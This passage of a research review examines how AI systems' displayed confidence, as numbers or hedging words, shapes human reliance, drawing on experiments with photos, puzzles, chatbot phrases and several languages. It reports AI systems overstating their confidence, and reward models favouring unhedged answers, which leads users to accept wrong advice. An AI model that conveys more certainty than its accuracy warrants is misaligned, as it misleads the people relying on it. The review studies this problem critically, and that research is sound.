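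Inflated confidence made wrong advice more persuasive but not right advice, probably in part because right advice had little room to become more persuasive. By the same rough estimate, people working with the calibrated AI already corrected about 77% of the mistakes it could have helped them correct. These were mostly on photographs they were unsure about, where a displayed confidence of 70% was enough to persuade them. The extra ten points of confidence could matter only when people were fairly sure of their own answer, and people are more often right when they are fairly sure.

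The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They conclude that misuse and disuse fully account for the lost accuracy. This adds little, because the accuracy gain is calculated from the same switches used to measure misuse and disuse, which made the result almost inevitable.

Overconfidence reduced the AI's benefit but didn't eliminate it. Participants scored 7.2 points higher with the overconfident AI than without it. Accepting its answer every time would have given them a score of 70%, about five points above the average person working alone, so they were still using their own knowledge to reject some of its mistakes.

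### Why so few people noticed

After the ten practice photographs, the researchers asked participants whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI answered correctly, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

Without feedback, participants could judge the AI's accuracy only by how often it agreed with them. With three cities to choose from, a person who is right 65% of the time and an AI that is right 70% of the time will agree on about half the photographs if their errors are independent. This rate is the same for all three AIs and lower than the average confidence of any of them. Anyone who treated their own answers as correct would therefore have judged all three AIs overconfident, including the underconfident one. The researchers conclude that people mostly assumed the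 AI's confidence was accurate.

Participants' trust ratings did not reveal the problem either. On a seven-point scale, trust in the AI's predictions averaged 5.0 in the underconfident group and 5.2 in both the calibrated and overconfident groups, which was not a significant difference. Yet the same people then followed the AI at very different rates (40.5%, 57.0% and 69.6%, respectively). A developer who surveyed these users about their trust would not have found out that the confidence display was misleading them.

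Participants were asked the recognition question before the main task, so the recognition rates don't capture later suspicion. Some participants may have become suspicious over the next 30 photographs, though they still had no feedback to base it on. The second experiment added feedback and told people how the AI was miscalibrated, which made recognition much more common.

### The cost of underconfidence

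In the city experiment, understating the AI's confidence was about as harmful as overstating it. The underconfident AI brought a net gain of 82 right answers and the overconfident one 91, a difference that is far from significant (p = 0.91). This weighs against making an AI understate its confidence on the grounds that too much checking is safer than too little.

With the underconfident AI, people corrected 147 wrong answers instead of 238, or about 48% of those available. They also gave up fewer right answers, 65 instead of 88. The misuse rate doesn't reflect this drop in lost right answers, because it was nearly the same for the underconfident and calibrated AIs. People probably switched less often to both right and wrong answers, so the proportion of bad switches barely changed.

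Compared with the calibrated AI, the underconfident one led people to abandon 23 fewer right answers but also to correct 91 fewer wrong ones. Understating confidence would be worthwhile only if talking someone out of a right answer were about four times as bad as leaving a wrong answer in place. That might be true in some settings. For example, a doctor may face more blame for abandoning a correct diagnosis because of an AI than for sticking to an incorrect one, although the patient is no better off in the second case. The ratio is very uncertain, since a difference of 23 answers between groups of 42 people could easily be due to chance.

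The size of the drop is consistent with people choosing whichever answer seems more likely to be right. The average participant was right 65% of the time, so someone who took the displayed confidence literally would follow an AI that displays 70% or 80% but not one that displays 60%. Understating confidence by ten points would matter much less for an AI that is right 95% of the time.

### Right answers with low confidence and wrong answers with high

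In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (March 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report a much larger difference between calibrated and miscalibrated confidence. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with an Italian phrase meaning that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer. The procedure never showed participants the correct solution.

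The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone had averaged about 26% correct. Fregosi and colleagues classed eight puzzles as calibrated, because the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They classed seven as miscalibrated, because it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The AI had medium confidence on the other five. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) but by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

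To separate the two kinds of error, Fregosi and colleagues use ratios of odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Automation bias, their term for overreliance, covers puzzles on which the AI was wrong:

$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{\text{odds(right at first, wrong afterward)}}{\text{odds(right at first, right afterward)}}$$

Conservatism bias, their term for underreliance, covers puzzles on which the AI was right:

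$$\text{conservatism bias} = \frac{\text{odds(wrong at first, wrong afterward)}}{\text{odds(wrong at first, right afterward)}}$$

A value of 1 means the harmful outcome is as common as the good one. To see roughly what these ratios mean, suppose 26 of every 100 first answers are right, as in the pilot.

| The AI's advice | Published ratio | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, high confidence | 0.46 | 9 of 26 right answers lost |
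| Wrong, low confidence | 0.14 | 4 of 26 right answers lost |
| Right, high confidence | 0.54 | 44 of 74 wrong answers corrected |
| Right, low confidence | 6.29 | 17 of 74 wrong answers corrected |

For the first row, 9 in 100 gives odds of 9/91 and 17 in 100 gives odds of 17/83. Their ratio is 0.48, close to the published figure. The counts also reproduce the accuracy gains of 20 and 2 points if the AI was right on four of the eight calibrated puzzles and three of the seven miscalibrated ones.

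High confidence therefore about doubled the rate at which people gave up a right answer for a wrong one. But most of the difference between 20 points and 2 arose because the puzzles were so hard that people had few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to fix. When confidence switched from low to high, people lost about five more right answers per 100 when the advice was wrong, and made about 27 more corrections when it was right. On an easier task, high confidence could add more losses than corrections.

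The automation bias ratio also leaves out most of the cases in which people could have over-relied on the AI, because it counts only people whose first answer was right, and about three quarters of first answers were wrong. Someone who switched from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer accepted bad advice, but that switch affects neither the ratio nor accuracy. It could still matter outside an experiment, because one mistake can be more dangerous than another and a person who trusts an AI's answer may stop looking for a better one.

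### What the puzzle experiment can and can't establish

Fregosi and colleagues conclude that well-calibrated confidence improves decisions, but their experiment doesn't quite test that, because nobody in it used a well-calibrated AI. All 184 people used the same AI, which labeled its confidence as high or low. The labels were appropriate (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one) on eight puzzles and misleading on seven, so they were close to useless overall. The researchers then sorted the puzzles by whether the label happened to be appropriate.

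This sorting almost guarantees a large difference as long as people pay any attention to the labels. If they follow confident advice more than hesitant advice, they do well on puzzles where the confident advice is right and the hesitant advice is wrong, and badly on the others. The 20-point and 2-point figures are therefore good evidence that people follow confidence labels, but weak evidence of how much a developer would gain by calibrating a real system.

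Calibration describes a set of answers, not a single one. A perfectly calibrated AI that shows 80% confidence is wrong one time in five, yet the puzzle experiment's definition would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. The experiment's item-by-item labels describe something much closer to discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this when they liken miscalibrated scores to poor metacognitive sensitivity.

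When the advice is wrong, the "miscalibrated" items and the "high confidence" items are the same. Automation bias is 0.46 for both, with identical confidence intervals, and 0.14 for both "calibrated" and "low confidence" items. These results are therefore a single finding about wrong advice. The experiment cannot show whether people accepted wrong advice because the AI was miscalibrated or because it sounded sure, and for wrong answers there may be no difference between the two.

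Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. If the wrong answers shown with high confidence happened to be the most tempting ones, an effect of the puzzles would be mistaken for an effect of the label. One result suggests that something like this happened. Automation bias was lowest for medium confidence (0.07), when it should have fallen between the values for low and high confidence if the label alone were responsible. The confidence intervals for low and medium overlap, so this might be chance. But the intervals throughout reflect the number of answers, not how much the results might vary with a different set of 20 puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues recommend that future work randomize the order and assign confidence by probability.

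Participants also rated how useful the advice was from 1 to 4, giving calibrated items 2.21 and miscalibrated ones 2.09. Fregosi and colleagues take this as a sign that people sensed the mismatch without being told. That is possible, but differences between the puzzles could just as easily explain a gap of 0.12. The gap in ratings between high-confidence and low-confidence advice was five times as large (2.48 against 1.87).

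### Inflated and reversed confidence

The city and puzzle experiments used different kinds of miscalibrated display. If an AI adds ten points to every confidence score, its better answers still rank higher, and a user who knew about the inflation could subtract ten points to recover the original scores. If an AI instead displays high confidence when it is wrong and low confidence when it is right, subtraction doesn't help, and the user has to do the opposite of what the display suggests.

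In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people on Prolific one-second animations of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour was most common and its confidence. Participants had to say whether the AI was right, and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The colours were actually equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time. The researchers assigned each person to one of four confidence displays: standard, inflated, deflated or reversed.

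People improved a great deal over the experiment's 50 trials. Their first ten trials show how they respond before they have learned much.

| Display | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 72% | 48% |
| Inflated | 88% | 50% | about 72% | 62% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 51% | 68% |

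(The typical confidences are the midpoints of the distributions that Li and Steyvers used. The "about 72%" follows from the inflated group's overall accuracy of 55%.)

Whether people accept an answer depends much more on the confidence displayed than on whether the answer is right. When the AI typically showed 73% confidence, people accepted 72% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones. When it typically showed 27%, they accepted 51% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. At around 50% confidence, they accepted 62% of wrong answers. This is better evidence than the puzzle experiment because each person was randomly assigned a display and the answers themselves contained no clues.

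As in the city experiment, inflated confidence led people to accept more wrong answers but no more right ones. Their acceptance of wrong answers rose by 14 percentage points, and their accuracy was 55% instead of 62%. Reversed confidence lowered accuracy further, to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Almost all of the additional harm came from people rejecting right answers. They accepted 68% of wrong answers with the reversed display and 62% with the inflated one, a difference that could be chance with about 50 people in each group.

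An AI that overstates its confidence in every answer can, at first, lead people to accept nearly as many wrong answers as one that is more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. But the second kind of AI does far more harm to the overall quality of people's decisions.

Deflated confidence, in contrast, did no visible harm in the first ten trials, when accuracy was again 62%. This result conflicts with the city experiment, probably because of what people believed at the start. From participants' choices, Li and Steyvers estimate that people initially took a displayed 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time. This AI was right only half the time, so people trusted it too much, and deflated confidence partly offset that error. In the city experiment, the AI was better than the average participant, and each correction that people rejected lowered their accuracy.

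Unlike in ordinary use, participants in the dot task had no answer of their own to weigh against the displayed confidence. They also received feedback from the first trial onward, so even these early rates reflect some learning, and people without feedback might have been misled more easily.

### Where the effect is small or absent

*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, September 2026) reports a study with tasks much closer to office work. In it, 780 employees in Türkiye were given 24 workplace problems, such as choosing a supplier or planning inventory. They made a first decision, saw an AI's recommendation with high or low confidence, and then decided again. On the 12 problems where the recommendation was wrong, participants made the right final decision 40.4% of the time when the AI showed high confidence and 45.1% when it showed low confidence.

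Mizrak and colleagues tested whether confidence affected accuracy differently depending on whether the advice was right, after adjusting for time pressure, complexity and participants' abilities. The result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066), so they do not count it as support for their hypothesis that confident wrong advice lowers accuracy, although the pattern is in the direction one would expect.

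The estimate points in the opposite direction from the hypothesis, so the result is not a near miss in its favour. In the adjusted model, high confidence multiplied the odds of a right decision by 1.85 when the advice was wrong, and by about 0.57 (1.85 × 0.31) when it was right. Taken at face value, this means high confidence helped people when the advice was wrong and hurt them when it was right. Neither pattern is plausible as an effect of confidence, and the first is not significant on its own (p = 0.21).

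The raw percentages and the statistical model probably contradict each other because of the problems used. Each problem had a fixed level of confidence, so comparing confidence levels also means comparing different problems, and only 12 of them had wrong advice. One unusually hard problem could produce a five-point gap, and so could the choice of what to adjust for. Although the study had plenty of participants, it had too few problems to settle whether confidence has an effect in this kind of work.

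After wrong advice, participants rated their own confidence at 62.8% on average when the AI had been highly confident and 55.9% when it had not, although they were less accurate in the first case. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own answers moves toward the AI's, which may also explain this difference. If so, overconfident advice also makes the people who accept it less likely to suspect that they have made a mistake. However, because the problems were fixed, this comparison has the same weakness as the one for accuracy.

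The earlier speed-dating result is the hardest to reconcile with the city experiment. Rechkemmer and Yin compared displays that differed by more than 20 points and found that switching changed by only 0.15 standard deviations. In the city experiment, a 20-point difference (60% against 80%) changed adoption by about 1.3 standard deviations, nearly nine times as much.

Part of the gap may be luck, since experiments with 42 people per group tend to overestimate the effects they detect. The narrow range of numbers each speed-dating participant saw can't easily explain the rest, because people in the city experiment also saw a range of only about 30 points.

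A more convincing explanation is that Rechkemmer and Yin told all their participants how accurate the AI had been on earlier data, while participants in the city experiment received no information about accuracy. Free feedback on accuracy also made confidence less persuasive in the experiments on human advisers. An experiment could test this explanation by inflating an AI's confidence equally for all participants and telling only half of them its true accuracy.

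## Do confident words mislead in the same way as confident numbers?

People respond to confident wording much as they respond to high percentages. They tend to accept answers that begin "I'm certain" and check those that begin "I'm not sure". Chatbots rarely show a number, so wording is usually the only sign of confidence a user gets. But words are less precise than numbers, and their effect varies between readers and languages. People also tend to trust answers that contain no words about confidence, so a plain answer can be about as persuasive as an emphatic one.

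### How people read particular phrases

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, first examined the wording that language models produce. Between June and November 2023, they put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of answers included wording that signalled certainty or doubt. This rose to 65% when the prompt asked for such wording. Across the prompts that asked for reasoning or a statement of certainty, 20% of answers contained a confident phrase and 14% contained a hedge (a phrase that signals doubt).

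Answers with a confident phrase were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers 32% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Of every 100 answers, about 20 were confident and 14 were hedged. About 9 of the confident answers and 10 of the hedged ones were wrong, so nearly half of the wrong answers with either kind of wording sounded confident. The wording therefore carried some information about whether an answer was right, but not much, with an AUC of about 0.60 on these figures.

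To find out how people read the phrases, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States 106 hard questions about capital cities. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and had to decide from the wording alone whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They got no feedback.

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
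| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "It's definitely" | 96% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

On average, people relied on 89% of answers that opened with a confident phrase and 10% of those that opened with a hedge. Small differences between phrases mean little, because one person more or less moves a figure by four points. For example, "I'm confident it's" scored 92% and "I am confident it's" scored 100%, though they mean the same thing. But the gap between "probable" (24%) and "likely" (68%) is too large to dismiss, and a developer who swapped one word for the other would see users behave very differently.

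Phrases in the middle of the range can also divide people. About half of the participants relied on "I'm pretty sure it's". Two people shown the same 70% might make different decisions because they accept different amounts of risk, but with "pretty sure" they may also disagree about how likely the answer is to be right.

Verbal probabilities also have a direction, positive or negative, as Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*. "It's possible" draws attention to the chance that an answer is right, and "it's not certain" to the chance that it is wrong, even if both describe the same odds. Taken literally, "I'm not 100% certain" is compatible with 99% confidence, yet only 8% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not 100% certain, maybe it's". The "maybe" must account for some of that, but more people would surely have relied on an AI that showed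 99%.

### When the wording is wrong

Zhou and colleagues also ran a 50-round game in which new participants saw complete answers from a simulated AI called Marvin and got feedback after every round. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look the answer up scored nothing. For one group of 25 people, Marvin always used confident phrases for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. For another 25, Marvin used confident phrases for five of its wrong answers in the first 20 rounds.

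In the early rounds, people who saw appropriate wording relied on 7% of the hedged answers, all of which were wrong. People who used the overconfident Marvin relied on 73% of the wrong answers that sounded confident. They relied on 81% of its confident answers overall, and 66% of those answers were right, so they must have relied on about 85% of the right ones. Their lower reliance on the wrong answers suggests that some people recognized a wrong answer or became wary after the first few errors, but most followed the wording.

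A jump from 7% to 73% is much bigger than any effect in the experiments with numbers. In Li and Steyvers's dot task, replacing low confidence with high raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 20 percentage points. The two results are not directly comparable, because phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I'm not certain, maybe" are closer to the ends of the scale than the percentages in the dot task were. Marvin's users could also avoid a doubtful answer without penalty by choosing to look up the correct one, whereas people in the dot task had to decide whether the AI was right.

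### The same confidence in another language

All of this evidence comes from English speakers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, all with advanced English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, again with only the opening words of an answer and no feedback. The same people read both languages, so a difference between the two can't arise just because one group is more trusting than another.

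People relied more on every kind of cue, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. German speakers relied somewhat less on confident phrases in German than in English. French speakers read the cues in much the same way in French and English.

Rathi and colleagues combined these results with a test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each language. They multiplied how often people relied on a confident phrase by how often the model was wrong when it used one.

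| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a confident phrase | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used one | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Product ("overreliance risk") | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The English column averages all three groups of bilinguals, so the top row mixes differences between languages with differences between people. French speakers, for example, relied on confident phrases 12 points less often than the English average, but Rathi and colleagues found that these speakers interpreted French and English cues in about the same way. They were probably more cautious in both languages.

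The bottom row gives the chance of being misled by an answer that contains a confident phrase, not by an answer in general. When GPT-4o expressed confidence in English, 42% of the phrases were strong ones. In German 53% were, and in Japanese no more than 41% could have been, because 59% were hedges. Multiplying these shares by the risks gives about 3.1% of answers in English, 5.1% in German and at most 4.8% in Japanese, so by this measure the risk is highest in German.

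Rathi and colleagues argue that extra hedging doesn't protect Japanese readers because they discount it. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a reader may take "I think it's X" as ordinary politeness and not as a warning. The result fits this explanation well, but the researchers took the phrases in each language from GPT-4o's output instead of translating a single list. The most common Japanese hedges meant "I think it's X", while the most common English ones were "it could be X" and "it might be X". Some of the difference could come from the Japanese hedges being milder. Either way, a developer who tunes a chatbot's hedges on English speakers can't assume that the translated versions will work.

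### Do hedges protect people from wrong answers?

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to what people do with a chatbot than a choice between "rely" and "look it up later". In September 2023, the researchers asked 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the workers saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. All of the workers could follow links or search the internet. The AI was right on four of the eight questions, and workers didn't learn which ones during the task.

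One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In two others, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). A fourth group worked without the AI.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
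| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. Based on an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain from first-person hedges to less overreliance on wrong answers, though some overreliance remained.

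The evidence that "I'm not sure" works and "it's not clear" doesn't is weak. The groups shown first-person and impersonal hedges did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, impersonal hedges had the larger effect. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, compared with 79.5% and 73.4% in the first-person group. The clearest difference between the two forms is that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system at all, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid them.

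Kim and colleagues also placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as an unhedged one, and the hedges couldn't help people work out which answers to doubt. People became more accurate because they relied on the search engine less, which helped because it was right only half the time and they could get 74% right without it. Deflated numbers did no early harm in the dot task for a similar reason. If the search engine had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges might well have lowered accuracy, as understated percentages did in the city experiment.

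Hedges may also have made people more careful with the AI in general. Workers in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of questions with hedged answers and 73.6% of those with unhedged ones, compared with 63.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. These figures come from separate statistical models, so they are only roughly comparable. Workers in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Most experiments with numerical confidence gave participants no way to check an answer, so they may miss one of the main benefits of showing doubt.

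A moderate tone may be better than either extreme. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a simulated language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty gave the best results for trust, satisfaction and performance, however accurate the AI was. If people used wording to estimate the AI's accuracy, a very accurate AI should have done best when it sounded sure. Medium uncertainty may have encouraged players to consider a suggestion without dismissing it or accepting it outright. The result may not hold for questions with a single right answer, because Codenames is a game of loose word associations, where a tentative suggestion is a natural starting point.

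### Longer explanations and better-matched words

A chatbot's answer usually comes with an explanation, which can also make readers more confident in it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) compared people's estimates of an AI's accuracy with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its answer as it computes it. Users normally don't see this number. The study covered 301 people in the United States and three models of the time: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each person read 40 answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Participants received no feedback.

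People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence, so much of the models' information about their own accuracy never reached the reader. People also overestimated accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, although the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. As a result, GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 got 50%, so someone who expected the models to perform as well as usual would have guessed too high.

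In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations reworded to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure" or a similar phrase. The explanations came in three lengths. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons. Participants' estimates of accuracy rose clearly with each step up in stated confidence.

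People also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and short ones more than none. The extra length didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without any, and the analysis favoured no real difference. Length thus acts like an unlabelled, inflated confidence score. Steyvers and Peters suggest that people without expertise in a subject may be especially susceptible to such superficial features, because they are worse at judging how much others know. In the 2024 experiments, however, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic did not judge GPT-3.5's answers significantly better.

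Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They used the ratings they already had rather than building such a system. Different participants had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on a question where internal confidence was low. In those ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

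Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because if "I am sure" raises people's estimates whatever the answer, attaching it to the answers most likely to be right must help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The result shows that words can convey a model's internal confidence to a reader, but the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain. People in the experiment saw wording unrelated to the model's confidence, and people who spent weeks using a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence might learn to rely on that wording much more.

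Matching the wording didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They gave the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better one, unless they can look it up or ask someone else. The calibrated percentages in Zhang and colleagues' experiment didn't improve accuracy either.

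Newer models also fail to put their internal confidence into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy even when nobody asks about confidence, but that their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. Matching wording to accuracy may therefore depend less on teaching models new facts about their accuracy than on getting the existing information into the text.

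### Which findings about numbers apply to words?

Two findings carry over well from numbers to words. People follow verbal confidence cues without good evidence that the cues are accurate, and a better signal doesn't ensure better decisions. The game with Marvin also provides good evidence that confident wording makes people accept wrong answers, although the groups were small and the participants knew almost nothing about the subject.

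The city experiment's main result is harder to apply to words. Adding ten points to every confidence score led people to accept more bad advice but no more good advice. An equivalent test with words would keep the answers the same and move every phrase one step up the scale, from "I think" to "I'm fairly sure" and from "I'm fairly sure" to "I'm certain". None of these studies did that. Zhou and colleagues put confident phrases on a few wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues added hedges at random, so neither experiment measures the effect of uniform exaggeration.

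It is also unclear whether information about an AI's accuracy makes its wording less persuasive, as it seems to do with percentages. The effect might be weaker for wording, because a user can subtract ten points from an inflated percentage but not from "I'm pretty sure". It might also be stronger, because people may find it easier to ignore an adviser's tone than a precise-looking figure.

Numbers aren't necessarily a better signal than words. *The Metacognitive Sensitivity of Verbal Expressions of Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, a May 2026 preprint, compared the two in people making judgements about what they had seen. Phrases such as "very likely" separated their right choices from their wrong ones more reliably than numerical reports did. A language model's phrases could be much less informative than a person's, but the result weakens the assumption that replacing a chatbot's words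 with percentages would automatically help.

### Answers with no confidence cue

Most chatbot answers in 2023 had no words signaling confidence or doubt, so how people read a plain answer may matter more than how they read any particular phrase. In Zhou and colleagues' test with capital cities, people relied on plain openings such as "The answer is…" 86% of the time, almost as often as on confident phrases (89%). Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on plain answers even more than on confident ones. In ordinary conversation, someone who knows the capital of France just names it, and adding "I'm certain" can suggest some doubt.

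Zhou and colleagues conclude that people take a missing cue as a sign of certainty, but their experiment measured reliance, not how confident people thought the AI was. People might rely on a plain answer because it seems certain or because nothing about it prompts them to question it. If people read plain answers as certain, a chatbot could use them only when its confidence is high and hedge otherwise, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. If people don't think about confidence until something reminds them to, an occasional hedge might make them more careful with plain answers too. The accuracy figures from Kim and colleagues' first-person group are weak evidence for this second effect.

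Training helps explain why plain answers are so common. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores possible answers according to what people are likely to prefer. Zhou and colleagues tested a public one from the OpenAssistant project. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human judgements behind it, hedges appeared in 5.0% of rejected answers and 4.5% of chosen ones. A model trained on even this small preference would learn to leave out hedges. GPT-4o added a confidence cue to only 29% of its English answers, even when Rathi and colleagues gave it ten examples of answers with one.

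*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) showed how far the mere presence of an answer can change what people do. Its five experiments varied whether people had access to AI advice and, in three of them, whether money was at stake. They did not vary the AI's displayed confidence, so they can't show whether a hedge would have changed the results.

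Marcoccia and colleagues asked a total of 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. People could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment that displayed the advice automatically instead of on request, they were 35% and 1%.

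People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In the experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, they were right on 10% of questions, compared with 28% for people without the AI. Yet their average confidence in their answers was 76 out of 100, compared with 30. Participants in Li and colleagues' experiment saw a percentage from the AI, but these participants became more confident without seeing one.

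Paying people ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one made them consult the AI a little less and answer more accurately. But in the experiment with automatic advice, they still declined to answer only 7% of the time, compared with 39% for people who had the same payments but no AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the AI was almost always wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. The researchers had picked the six questions to defeat this particular model, and several stronger models often got all but the hardest one right. Someone used to getting good answers about films from a chatbot had some reason to trust this one.

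## How quickly do people learn that displayed confidence is wrong?

How quickly people learn that displayed confidence is wrong depends as much on the evidence they get as on how well they use it. When the error is large and feedback is immediate, they can learn to correct for it within about 50 answers. In ordinary use, people seldom find out whether each answer was right, and even when they do, a ten-point error is hard to detect.

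### How many answers someone has to check

Suppose an AI displays 80% confidence on answers that are right 70% of the time. A user who checks each answer starts out thinking that 70% and 80% accuracy are equally likely. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 1.5, the ratio of the error rates (0.30/0.20). Each right answer multiplies those odds by 0.875 (0.70/0.80), which lowers them by an eighth.

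Taking logarithms turns these multipliers into amounts that add up. If the AI's true accuracy is $a$ and it displays confidence $c$, each checked answer adds on average

$$a\,\ln\frac{a}{c} + (1-a)\,\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

Each checked answer adds an average of 0.7 × (−0.134) + 0.3 × 0.405, or about 0.028, to the log odds. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.0. An ideal observer, who draws exactly the right conclusion from every result, therefore needs about 106 checked answers on average.

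| True accuracy | Displayed confidence | Average evidence per answer | Checked answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.511 | 6 |
| 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.187 | 16 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.044 | 67 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.028 | 106 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.022 | 139 |

The second row uses GPT-6 Sol's averages on medical examination questions, as if every answer had the average confidence. The model's overconfidence there is 1.5 times the ten points in the fourth row, but detecting it takes less than a sixth as many answers. Errors should be very rare at 97% confidence, so each one is strong evidence of overconfidence.

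Users can detect miscalibration only from the answers they check, so someone who checks one answer in ten would have to use the AI more than a thousand times to detect the error in the fourth row. Real users are also slower than the ideal observer because they don't know in advance that the accuracy is either 80% or 70%.

Most experiments are too short for people to learn that displayed confidence is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that the typical one had 30 trials and no outcome feedback. Even with feedback on all 30, an ideal observer facing a ten-point error in displayed confidence would typically reach odds of only about 2.3 to 1 that the error exists. Participants who fail to notice the error in such a study may have had too little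 evidence.

### What agreement can reveal

Without outcome feedback, a user's main evidence is whether the AI agrees with their own judgement. Suppose a question has two options, the user is right with probability $u$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

$$ua + (1-u)(1-a)$$

A user who is right 75% of the time will agree with the AI on 65% of questions if the AI is 80% accurate and on 60% if it is 70% accurate. This ten-point difference in accuracy produces only a five-point difference in agreement, which takes much longer to detect.

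| User's own accuracy | Agreement if the AI is 80% accurate | Agreement if the AI is 70% accurate | Answers needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (same as feedback) | 80% | 70% | 106 |
| 95% | 77% | 68% | 142 |
| 75% | 65% | 60% | 556 |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

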